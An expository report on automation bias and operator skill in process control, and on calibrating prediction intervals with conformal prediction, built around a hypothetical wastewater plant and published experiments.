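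Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the devices that release air into the wastewater tank slowly clog. A closed-loop controller keeps ammonium at 3.0 mg/L by running the blowers harder, so the outlet reading looks normal until the blowers reach full power. An operator raising the air by hand every day would probably notice the problem much sooner. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual changes in what they control, and that they fail in an obvious way.

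Advisory mode avoids some of these problems because the operator still carries out the actions. But Bainbridge argued that people react more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out the steps themselves, and that they get no practice at working them out. *Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with a few earlier studies, and later experiments have tested parts of that argument.

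### Relying too much and too little

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability justifies. It causes no error if the system happens to be right. Automation bias shows in decisions, when an operator follows an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it or misses a problem because the automation gave no alert.

Automation bias leads to errors of omission and errors of commission. If a solvent kills the bacteria at the wastewater plant, the oxygen level rises. An operator who overlooks the rise when the software gives no alarm makes an error of omission. If the software wrongly diagnoses strong sewage and recommends more air, adding it despite the rising oxygen is an error of commission.

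Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who had 80 students operate a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed, these students did much worse than those who had only the flight instruments, although both groups had the same instruments.

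Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites an earlier study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. The paper also describes how US Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three people. The crews followed the system's classification of the targets even though they had noticed it was unreliable.

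People can also rely on software too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this error algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people could stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

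Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge also cited a study in which results were worse with a computer aid than without it. The operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work.

One operator can make both errors. Suppose the wastewater model forecasts 4.3 mg/L at the outlet if the air supply stays the same. The operator adds air, and three hours later the measurement is 3.6 mg/L. The forecast may have been exactly right for an unchanged air supply, but it looks like a false alarm to the operator. An operator who draws that conclusion may ignore the next warning, yet still accept the absence of a warning on other days as proof that nothing is wrong.

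### Following a wrong diagnosis

Psychologists in Berlin studied these errors with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system controls oxygen, pressure and other conditions automatically. When a valve or sensor fails, the operator has to identify the fault, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students for about a day and then divided them into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. A second received an automatic diagnosis of each fault, and a third received both the diagnosis and a list of actions to take. The fourth had an aid that carried out the whole repair procedure once the student approved it. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not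 perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

All the students worked without an aid for the first 40 minutes. Three of the groups then had an aid for two hours. It diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the final one wrongly.

| Group | Correct diagnoses of the 18 ordinary faults | Average time to the correct repair order | Students who misdiagnosed the final fault |
|---|---|---|---|
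| No aid | 91% | Longer than with any aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | About 100% | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | About 100% | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair after approval | About 100% | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Altogether, 18 of the 42 aided students followed the wrong diagnosis. The differences between the three aids were too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size.

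The aid still did more good than harm if every misdiagnosis is equally harmful. Over the 18 ordinary faults, it added about 1.6 correct diagnoses per student (9 percent of 18). On the final fault, it reduced correct diagnoses by about 0.36 per student, because 57 percent of aided students were right, compared with 93 percent of unaided students. The aid is therefore worth having unless a mistake caused by wrong advice is more than about four and a half times as harmful as an ordinary one. In a real plant it might be, because an aid is most likely to be wrong about unusual faults, and some of those are serious.

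Of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show it was wrong. They spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the advice. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge said much the same of people who copy readings into a log.

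A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this suspicion. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and how those readings compared. Errors of commission had three causes. Some students had not checked everything, some had noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway, and some had opened the right readings but could not report what they showed. Requiring operators to open certain displays before approving a recommendation would therefore prevent only some of these errors.

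The first experiment also tested Bainbridge's point about lost skill. When the researchers took the aids away for the last 40 minutes, none of the groups had become worse at diagnosis. Students who had carried out the actions themselves had become better at keeping the oxygen within limits, while those whose aid had done this for them had become slightly worse. The skill that declined was the one the software had taken over, although two hours is very short compared with a career.

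### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If practice maintains skills, operators should recover less well from a failure when the software had been doing more of the work. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages of the work or does more within one stage.

The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by how automated they were and measured how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). With more automation, performance was better while everything worked (0.51) but worse when the automation failed and people had to work by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, was also lower (−0.29).

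The decline after a breakdown seemed much steeper when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information (−0.90). But that figure appears to come from only two experiments, both by the Berlin group. The result for situation awareness is also hard to interpret, because the researchers counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students.

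Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning then studied licensed nuclear operators in realistic simulations and did not find the trade-off. In a reply to a critic, they accepted that the meta-analysis had selected its experiments reasonably, but doubted that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in a complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

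Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argued that changes to the model could answer some of the criticism of its usefulness to designers. Wickens had worked on the meta-analysis and helped develop the idea of stages.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Licensed operators have years of experience and regular simulator training, so a few hours with an automatic system will hardly affect their skills. Students who learned a task the day before have had much less practice. Nuclear operators also work in crews with written procedures, and a colleague may notice what one person misses. This is only a partial safeguard, since the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found automation bias in both teams and individuals, and in both experts and novices.

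In AutoCAMS, the aid does most of the task that the researchers measure, so its failure shows immediately. In a nuclear control room, one automated function is a small part of the work, so changing its level of automation may make little difference to how the crew handles an emergency. Licensed operators are also scarce, so studies of them tend to be small. Because crews vary a great deal, a small study can easily miss a moderate effect.

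Expertise alone probably does not remove the trade-off. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. Accurate aids helped the pilots, but inaccurate ones made them perform worse than they did with no aid. Inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended an action than when they only showed where the ice was.

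The evidence therefore gives reason to expect a trade-off when one person depends on one aid for a narrow task, a description that fits the wastewater operator better than a nuclear crew. The evidence does not support a general figure for how much worse recovery becomes with each additional level of automation, and experiments lasting a few hours cannot measure how ten years of supervising changes an operator.

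### AI guidance in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu and colleagues compared alarm systems on a simulated formaldehyde plant, but their results left open whether AI support helped. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used the same simulated plant to examine workload and attention more closely in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*.

One study reports on 47 chemical engineering graduate students, although the reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48. Both groups had alarms, process displays and on-screen procedures. The larger group also had a panel that named the likely cause of a problem, sometimes before an alarm sounded, and showed a shortened procedure. If a step required a particular setting, such as how far to open a valve, the panel recommended an exact value.

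Two kinds of model produced this advice. A probability model, built from expert knowledge and the physics of the plant, identified the fault and selected the steps. A reinforcement-learning model calculated the setting. As a safeguard, the system is designed to show the exact setting only if it falls within the probability model's range, and otherwise to show only the range.

Each student worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

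- The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the student had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and the student had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A temperature control failed and set off many alarms, and the student had to keep the reactor from overheating while a field worker made the repair.

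Students with the AI panel reacted sooner, recovered faster and carried out the prescribed actions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms, opened fewer process displays and reported a lower workload. But the final consequences, such as a plant shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues mostly chart the results as averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

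The AI group scored lower on both situation awareness questionnaires. The paper's results and discussion are consistent with this, but its abstract and conclusion describe awareness as higher with the AI. The results section is more reliable because it reports the comparison itself. Eye-tracking also showed that students in the AI group looked mainly at the AI's suggestions and less at the procedures.

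The AI group's lower awareness score may partly reflect a calmer task, so it does not prove that the guidance made students understand the plant less well. The AI group had fewer alarms, and across both groups, students who had more alarms tended to score higher on one of the awareness questionnaires. Within the AI group, students who kept closer to the recommended settings had higher awareness scores and recovered faster. Following the advice may have helped them, or those who understood the plant better may have found the advice easier to follow.

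The panel helped less in the scenario with many alarms. The AI group was less accurate and reported a higher workload than in the easier scenarios. The recommended cooling setting kept changing abruptly, and a student who was also answering alarms could not keep up. Google's operators had made a similar complaint when they manually carried out recommendations for cooling data centres.

Abbas and colleagues also compared a few individuals in the AI group. Those who knew the process industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, while the one who knew it least relied on the AI's suggestions. One student worked from the procedures, followed the AI poorly and failed, but still gave the AI a high score for trust. The researchers thought this student believed the advice would have worked. These are single cases, but they show why a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for recording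 what operators do.

The researchers proposed that software could also monitor the operator. A statistical model used records of the process, the alarms and the students' clicks to identify those who would fail in the alarm-flood scenario. It was 95.8 percent accurate and often identified them well before the failure. The researchers decided which of the model's states meant "failure" by comparing its output with the results of students who had failed, so the figure needs to be confirmed with new participants.

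The aids in AutoCAMS and the formaldehyde plant gave short messages in a fixed form. A language model could also explain its diagnosis and answer questions. If the diagnosis is wrong, that might help an operator find the reading that contradicts it, but a fluent explanation might make the operator less likely to look.

### Practising for failures

The Berlin group also tested whether operators check a diagnostic aid more carefully if they have seen it fail. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people on AutoCAMS in 2008 and exposed some of them to rare wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but their checks were still incomplete. About a fifth of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the final test, and most of those who did had checked too little.

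The effect did not carry over to a different kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, again had 24 participants, but this time the failures in training were missed alarms. Participants who had experienced missed alarms watched for them more carefully and made fewer errors of omission, but they did not check the diagnoses any better or make fewer errors of commission. According to Manzey and colleagues, 75 percent of the participants in this study followed a wrong diagnosis.

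*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but they also show that the right training can reduce the neglect that leads to many of the errors. Operators at the wastewater plant would need practice with wrong forecasts as well as with problems the system fails to warn about.

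Such training could also make operators distrust the aid too much. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures of the aid had a stronger effect than a run of correct diagnoses. Dietvorst's experiments suggest that people may reject a good model after seeing it make mistakes. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Trainers can reduce this risk by staging failures only in the simulator and showing operators how often the aid is right in normal use.

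Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their manual skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, by practising on a simulator. A short period works for a process that responds within minutes, but the wastewater plant has a three-hour delay, so a simulator is more useful there.

No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this criticism to specialists who treat differences in how people work as a risk that must be controlled. It argues that few of these specialists' solutions would work if people couldn't adapt.

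As automation improves, operators use this training less often, so each use costs more. If a plant's software fails once in five years, its operators must be able to handle the failure but have almost no chance to learn how on the job. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

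## How a prediction is given a calibrated interval

The operator at the hypothetical wastewater plant cannot judge a forecast of 3.7 mg/L against the limit of 4.0 without knowing how far off such forecasts usually are. A prediction interval provides this information if someone has checked its stated probability against actual results.

### Three kinds of interval

Engineers use three kinds of range that look alike on a screen but mean different things. Suppose they collect 100 independent ammonium readings under the same conditions, with an average m of 3.2 mg/L and a standard deviation s of 0.5 mg/L.

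A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the true average under those conditions. For a large number of readings n, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

m ± 1.96·s/√n,

which is 3.1 to 3.3 mg/L here. The 95% describes the procedure. If the engineers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of their ranges would contain the true average.

A prediction interval is a range for a future measurement. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval is roughly

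m ± 1.96·s·√(1 + 1/n),

or 2.2 to 4.2 mg/L, about ten times as wide. Collecting 10,000 readings would shrink the confidence interval to a hundredth of a milligram either side of the average, but would hardly change the prediction interval, because the next reading would scatter just as much.

To build a Bayesian credible interval, engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe before seeing the data. They update it with the readings to get a range that contains the unknown quantity with 95 percent probability, given the prior and the model. The quantity can be the true average or the next reading. A credible interval for the next reading is also a prediction interval, but its probability matches observed frequencies only if the prior and the model describe the plant well.

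The operator needs a prediction interval because the legal limit applies to the ammonium that leaves the plant, not to a long-run average. An operator who mistook 3.1 to 3.3 for the range of the next reading would think that reading would be well below the limit, but with these numbers about one reading in 18 would exceed it.

Technical papers often confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. *Multi-Component Systems Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, which forecasts when machines will fail, refers to "95% prediction confidence intervals". *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses "confidence interval" for a range that should contain a single response value. *Physics-informed gaussian process regression for reproducible and uncertainty-aware CO2 injectivity prediction* gives a true confidence interval, from 0.643 to 0.989, for a model's R², the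 share of the variation that the model explains. That range describes the model's overall score, not how wrong its next forecast may be. Buyers of forecasting software therefore need to know what its ranges are supposed to contain.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Engineers test prediction intervals on past cases that the model did not learn from. If case i has an interval from Lᵢ to Uᵢ and a measured value yᵢ, then over n cases

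coverage = (1/n) · Σ 1[Lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ Uᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the interval contains the value and 0 if it doesn't. The stated probability is usually written 1 − α, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The intervals are calibrated if

coverage ≈ 1 − α.

*EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from sewage measurements, calls a model overconfident if its coverage is below the stated probability and underconfident if it is above. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) counts intervals as valid if coverage is at least the stated probability, because many applications can tolerate some extra coverage.

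A small test gives only a rough estimate of coverage. With 100 independent cases, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 90% interval typically varies by about 3 percentage points, so 87% coverage doesn't prove a fault. Engineers should also test more than one level. In *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025), intervals for a simulated water network covered 90.1% of values at the 90% level. But they were too wide at the 80% level, where they covered 87.6%, and slightly too narrow at the 95% level, where they covered 93.4%.

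Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, measured by

mean width = (1/n) · Σ (Uᵢ − Lᵢ).

Calibration is easy without sharpness. Suppose 90 percent of last year's readings at the wastewater plant fell between 0.8 and 3.9 mg/L. Software that displayed "0.8 to 3.9" every hour would be calibrated as long as this year resembled last year. But the range would be the same on a quiet night and on the morning of a storm, so it could not help anyone decide when to add air.

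*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026), a study of Indian electricity prices, measured how much wider intervals can become for a little extra coverage. One model's 80% intervals covered 81.2% of prices, with a mean width of 1,395 rupees per megawatt-hour. Another model's covered 83.2% but were 2.56 times as wide. Both models met the 80% target, but the first model's narrower intervals were far more informative.

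The interval score combines width and misses in one number, and lower is better. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) credits it to Gneiting and Raftery. For one case it is

(U − L) + (2/α)·(distance by which y lies outside the interval).

At the 90% level, a miss of 1 mg/L raises the score as much as 20 mg/L of extra width. If the reading is 4.2 mg/L, an interval from 2.4 to 4.0 scores 1.6 + 20 × 0.2 = 5.6, and the historical range scores 3.1 + 20 × 0.3 = 9.1. If the reading is 3.5 mg/L, both intervals contain it, so their scores equal their widths, 1.6 and 3.1.

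### Noise in the process and gaps in the model

A forecast can be wrong because the process is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks information (epistemic uncertainty).

Households and factories discharge irregularly to the wastewater plant, and the ammonium sensor's readings vary a little even in still water. This noise remains no matter how many years of records the model learns from. But if those records include only two episodes of melting snow, the forecast for a third may be far off because the model had too few examples. More records of snowmelt would reduce this error.

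What counts as noise depends on what the plant measures. A factory's irregular discharge counts as noise until the utility installs a flow meter on the factory's drain. The model can then predict part of it.

A prediction interval has to allow for both the noise in the readings and the gaps in the model. If it includes only the noise, it will be too narrow in the rare conditions that are hardest to learn from past records. An interval based only on the gaps may shrink almost to nothing on an ordinary day, even though the readings still scatter.

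### Intervals that come straight from a model

Several kinds of model produce a range along with their forecast. One is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes. Its forecast is a weighted combination of past outcomes, usually with the most weight on cases that resemble the present one. Its range is narrow where there are many similar cases and wider where there are few.

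An ensemble is a set of models, often neural networks trained from different random starting points. Each network can output a forecast and an estimate of the noise. The total variance is then

average of the networks' noise variances + variance of their forecasts.

Suppose five networks forecast 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 mg/L, and each estimates noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The noise contributes 0.16 to the variance, and the disagreement between networks adds 0.02. The total of 0.18 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.42. If the errors are normal, the 90% interval is 3.2 ± 0.7, or 2.5 to 3.9 mg/L.

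Quantile regression trains a model to output a value that the measurement should stay below with a chosen probability τ. During training, the output q incurs a penalty of

τ·(y − q) if the measurement y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) if it is below.

For τ = 0.95, raising q by a small amount reduces the penalty by 0.95 per unit for every measurement above q and adds 0.05 per unit for every measurement below it. These effects balance when 5% of measurements are above q. One model for τ = 0.05 and another for τ = 0.95 together give a 90% interval.

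These ranges are often too narrow. A flexible model fits its training data closely, including some of the noise, so its errors there are smaller than its errors on new data. The networks in an ensemble learn from the same records, so their predictions can be similar and all be wrong. Assuming a normal distribution can also hide large errors. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* found that kurtosis, a measure of the weight of extreme values, reached 331.9 in sensor data from the Danish Avedøre plant, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. In some of the data, more than 35 percent of readings were zero. It concluded that a normal distribution would give systematically miscalibrated probabilities.

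*Extreme conformal prediction* tested several models of river flow over 38 years, and in most cases the models' own ranges contained too few observations. *Diffusion-based Time Series Forecasting for Sewerage Systems* (2025) found that a model's own range missed part of the signal measured in a real sewer network. A correction based on conformal prediction, which sets the width from a model's past errors, widened the range enough to contain the whole signal. A noisier sensor needed a larger correction.

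A conformal correction can make intervals too wide. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) also compared ensembles before and after the correction. The corrected intervals were wider, and for one of the simulated systems they contained more than the stated 90 percent of values.

### Split conformal prediction

A simple way to set the width is to multiply the standard deviation of the model's errors on held-out data by 1.96, which gives a 95% interval. *A robust multi-location evaluation of a machine learning framework* did this for wind power and got 93% coverage. The 1.96 multiplier is right only if the errors are normally distributed. Conformal prediction also uses errors on held-out data, but it ranks them, so it needs no assumption about their distribution.

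Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over decades, according to Angelopoulos and Bates's *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The version that is easiest to use in a plant is split conformal prediction. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, showed that its guarantee holds with any forecasting model, even one whose own assumptions are false. The method has four steps:

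1. Divide the past data into two parts. Train the model on one part and hold back the other, which contains n cases.
2. Run the trained model on each held-back case and record the absolute error, sᵢ = |yᵢ − forecastᵢ|.
3. Sort the errors and find the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this error q.
4. For each new forecast, give the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q.

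Suppose the wastewater utility holds back 99 cases and wants 90% intervals. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 mg/L and the new forecast is 3.2, the interval is 2.4 to 4.0 mg/L, so its upper end is at the legal limit. For a forecast of 3.7, the same calculation gives 2.9 to 4.5.

The same 99 errors provide intervals at other levels. The errors in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

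| Stated probability | Rank of the error used | Error (mg/L) | Interval for a forecast of 3.2 (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50th | 0.3 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| 80% | 80th | 0.6 | 2.6 to 3.8 |
| 90% | 90th | 0.8 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| 95% | 95th | 1.1 | 2.1 to 4.3 |
| 99% | 99th | 1.9 | 1.3 to 5.1 |

The 99% interval depends only on the largest error. At any higher level, k would be 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the method gives an infinitely wide interval. A finite interval requires at least 9 held-back cases at the 90% level, 19 at 95%, 99 at 99% and 9,999 at 99.99%. With the river data in *Extreme conformal prediction*, the standard method gave infinite intervals at the two highest levels, so the study used a statistical model of extreme values to obtain finite ones.

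### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the n held-back cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from an unchanging process are exchangeable. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as the statistical counterpart of a stable, in-control process. Deming's funnel is stable in this sense as long as nobody moves it.

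The proof takes only a few lines:

- The model learned from other data, so it treats all n + 1 cases by the same fixed rule. If the cases are exchangeable, their errors are too.
- Suppose no two errors are equal. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest of the n + 1 errors, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Its rank is therefore k or lower with probability k/(n + 1).
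- The new error has rank k or lower exactly when it is smaller than q, the k-th smallest held-back error. The interval then contains the new measurement.
- Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, the probability k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the probability is also less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Equal errors can only raise the coverage. In the example, the probability is exactly 90/100.

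The proof that conformal prediction gives calibrated intervals holds even when the forecasts are inaccurate. A poor model makes larger errors and gets wider intervals, but they contain the true value as often as a good model's do.

The probability is an average over all the sets of cases that the engineers might have held back. For any particular set, the long-run coverage may be somewhat higher or lower. With a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 99 independent errors and about 1 point for 999.

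Hourly readings from a plant are not independent. If a storm makes the 10:00 forecast wrong, the 11:00 forecast is probably wrong in the same direction. Ninety-nine consecutive hours cover only about four days, so the utility would do better to hold back hours from many different weeks. *Physics-informed and event-aware forecasting of ammonia emissions* (2026) grouped ten-minute readings from chicken manure composting reactors into one-hour blocks and ranked the largest error in each block. This makes the ranked errors less dependent on each other, but the resulting intervals are wider than a single reading would need. A plant that changes over time violates exchangeability more seriously and needs other methods.

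### Letting the width follow the conditions

Split conformal prediction gives every forecast an interval of the same width, even though some hours are harder to predict than others. Suppose 80 percent of hours are dry and 20 percent are stormy. If the intervals cover 95 percent of the dry hours and only 70 percent of the stormy ones, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. This meets a 90 percent coverage guarantee, but the intervals are least reliable in stormy hours, when the plant is most likely to break its limit.

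*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* found a gap of this kind. One model's 80% intervals covered 81% of all prices but only 64% of the lowest ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution of the data, no method can produce useful intervals with guaranteed coverage under every exact condition.

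A partial solution is to calculate a separate width for each type of condition. The composting study did this for two operating regimes and six forecast horizons. But each group then needs enough held-back cases of its own, and a plant may have very few from storms.

Conformalized quantile regression lets the width vary without dividing the data into groups. Romano and colleagues introduced it in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019). Engineers first train two quantile models on the training data, one for α/2 and one for 1 − α/2, which give a raw interval from a(x) to b(x) under conditions x. For each held-back case they then calculate

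Eᵢ = max(a(xᵢ) − yᵢ, yᵢ − b(xᵢ)).

This score is the distance by which the measurement missed the raw interval, or a negative number if the measurement fell inside it. The engineers find the k-th smallest score, Q, using the same k as before. The final interval runs from a(x) − Q to b(x) + Q.

Q is positive if the raw intervals were too narrow and negative if they were too wide, so it widens them in the first case and narrows them in the second. The proof is the same as before, with these scores in place of the absolute errors.

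Suppose Q is 0.1 mg/L at the wastewater plant. On a calm night, the quantile models give an interval of 2.9 to 3.5 mg/L, which Q widens to 2.8 to 3.6. On a stormy morning, they give 2.3 to 4.4, which Q widens to 2.2 to 4.5. If the forecast is 3.2 in both cases, the fixed-width method would give 2.4 to 4.0 each time, exaggerating the risk at night and understating it in the storm.

The correction Q is the same everywhere, so only the raw intervals vary with the conditions. If the quantile models learned little about storms, the final intervals can still be too narrow during storms, even though their average coverage is correct.

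### An upper bound

The wastewater operator does not have to worry about ammonium being lower than forecast. A two-sided 90% interval may therefore be unsuitable, because it does not show how the remaining 10% divides between readings above the interval and readings below it.

Forecast errors in a plant are often lopsided. Suppose that, of the nine held-back errors larger than 0.8 mg/L, ammonium was higher than forecast in seven and lower in two. The chance of a reading above 4.0 mg/L is then about 7 percent, compared with 5 percent if the errors were evenly split.

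Engineers can get an upper bound directly by using signed errors, measurement minus forecast, in step 2. They sort these errors from most negative to most positive and add the k-th to the forecast. If the 90th smallest signed error is 0.7 mg/L, the 90% upper bound for a forecast of 3.2 mg/L is 3.9 mg/L. By the same proof, the measurement should stay at or below this bound in at least 90 percent of cases on average. A display should make clear whether it shows an upper bound or a two-sided interval, because "90%" means something different next to 3.9 than next to 2.4 to 4.0.

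### Intervals tested on plant data

Studies of plant models often report how accurate the forecasts are without testing any intervals. *Research on prediction algorithm of effluent quality* lists nine earlier works on predicting or controlling wastewater treatment and criticises two of them for giving no measure of uncertainty.

A study can also give intervals without showing how often they contain the true value. Khaled, Mallak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Quantification for Wastewater Treatment Energy Prediction*, used 1,000 daily records from about six years to forecast the daily energy use of Melbourne Water's Eastern Treatment Plant. Their model has seven rules, each of which applies a formula under certain conditions, such as moderate wind. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Here the degree is a range, so the model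 calculates a lower and an upper output and forecasts their midpoint.

The ranges show engineers where the model has too little information. One rule had wide ranges for medium-to-low wind speeds because the records for those speeds were sparse or inconsistent. A purely statistical interval would not have shown which input the uncertainty came from.

Khaled and colleagues report a typical error of 41.1 megawatt-hours, or 12.3 percent on average by a related measure. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had lower errors of 35.3 megawatt-hours and 10.4 percent. They report no coverage, mean width or stated probability for the intervals. Training adjusted the two outputs only to make their midpoint accurate, so nothing made the range wide enough to contain a given share of days. The formulas also do not ensure that the "lower" output is the smaller one. The researchers acknowledge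 that the method mainly addresses gaps in the model, and they leave noise in the process to later work.

These omissions matter because Khaled and colleagues suggest that narrow intervals could justify automated responses. Without a coverage figure, nobody can tell whether a narrow interval reflects an accurate forecast or an overconfident one. They could have set aside 99 of the 1,000 days for split conformal prediction, to give the model intervals with a stated coverage probability, and tested those intervals on a further set of days.

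Two other studies of working plants measured both coverage and width. In *Cross-Modal Interaction Fusion-Based Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Method for Industrial Froth Flotation Concentrate Grade* (2025), a model estimated the grade of tungsten concentrate from 1,800 photographs of froth, because laboratory results typically take one to two hours. In *Enhancing Operational Safety with Conformal Prediction in Soft Sensors*, Diniz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) estimated the flow of ore on a conveyor belt at a Brazilian company's copper plant from the current drawn by the belt's motor. The scale that weighs the ore is far downstream, so its readings arrive late.

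| Plant and method | Target | Coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten, quantile regression with conformal correction | 90% | 85.1% | 6.34 (grade) |
| Tungsten, errors from similar photographs only | 90% | 92.2% | 7.94 (grade) |
| Copper ore, last 40 errors | 95% | 84.9% | 244 tonnes per hour |
| Copper ore, last 100 errors | 95% | 95.3% | 287 tonnes per hour |

The tungsten study favors the second method, which bases each interval on the held-back photographs most similar to the new one. It attributes the other method's low coverage to biased quantile estimates. But the study used only about 180 photographs to set the widths and about 180 to test them. With samples that small, even a correctly calibrated method would typically miss its target coverage by about 3 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference. The researchers also tuned the favored method's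 width on the same held-back photographs, so the simple proof does not apply to it.

At the copper plant, Diniz and colleagues added intervals to a simple formula already in industrial use. They replaced the fixed set of held-back errors with a moving window of the most recent ones. They tested the method on recorded data from a single day, with a reading every second, but have not yet tried it in live operation. Calculating the intervals took less than a tenth of a second, which is fast enough for an ordinary industrial controller.

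The shortfall with 40 errors is too large to be explained by the size of the window. If the errors were exchangeable, the 39th smallest of 40 would give coverage of 39/41, or 95 percent, and even the 38th would give 93 percent. Errors recorded a second apart are probably far from exchangeable. After a steady period, all 40 errors in the window are small, so the interval is still narrow when the ore flow begins to change.

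## Where calibration fails in a running plant

At the copper plant, intervals based on the last 40 errors missed their coverage target overall, so an ordinary coverage test revealed the problem. Other intervals meet their target overall but still fail under some conditions, as in the example of dry and stormy hours. Upsets are much rarer than the storms in that example, so coverage during upsets can be even worse while the overall average still meets the target.

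### A correct average that hides the upsets

Suppose the invented wastewater plant runs normally in 98 percent of hours and is in an upset in the other 2 percent. Its 90% intervals contain the measured ammonium in 91.5 percent of normal hours but in only 16.5 percent of upset hours. Overall coverage is

0.98 × 91.5 + 0.02 × 16.5 = 90 percent.

A supplier can truthfully claim 90% coverage for this software even though the measurement falls outside the interval in about 146 of the roughly 175 hours the plant spends in upsets each year. A test on 100 randomly chosen hours would probably not reveal this, because only about two of them would come from upsets.

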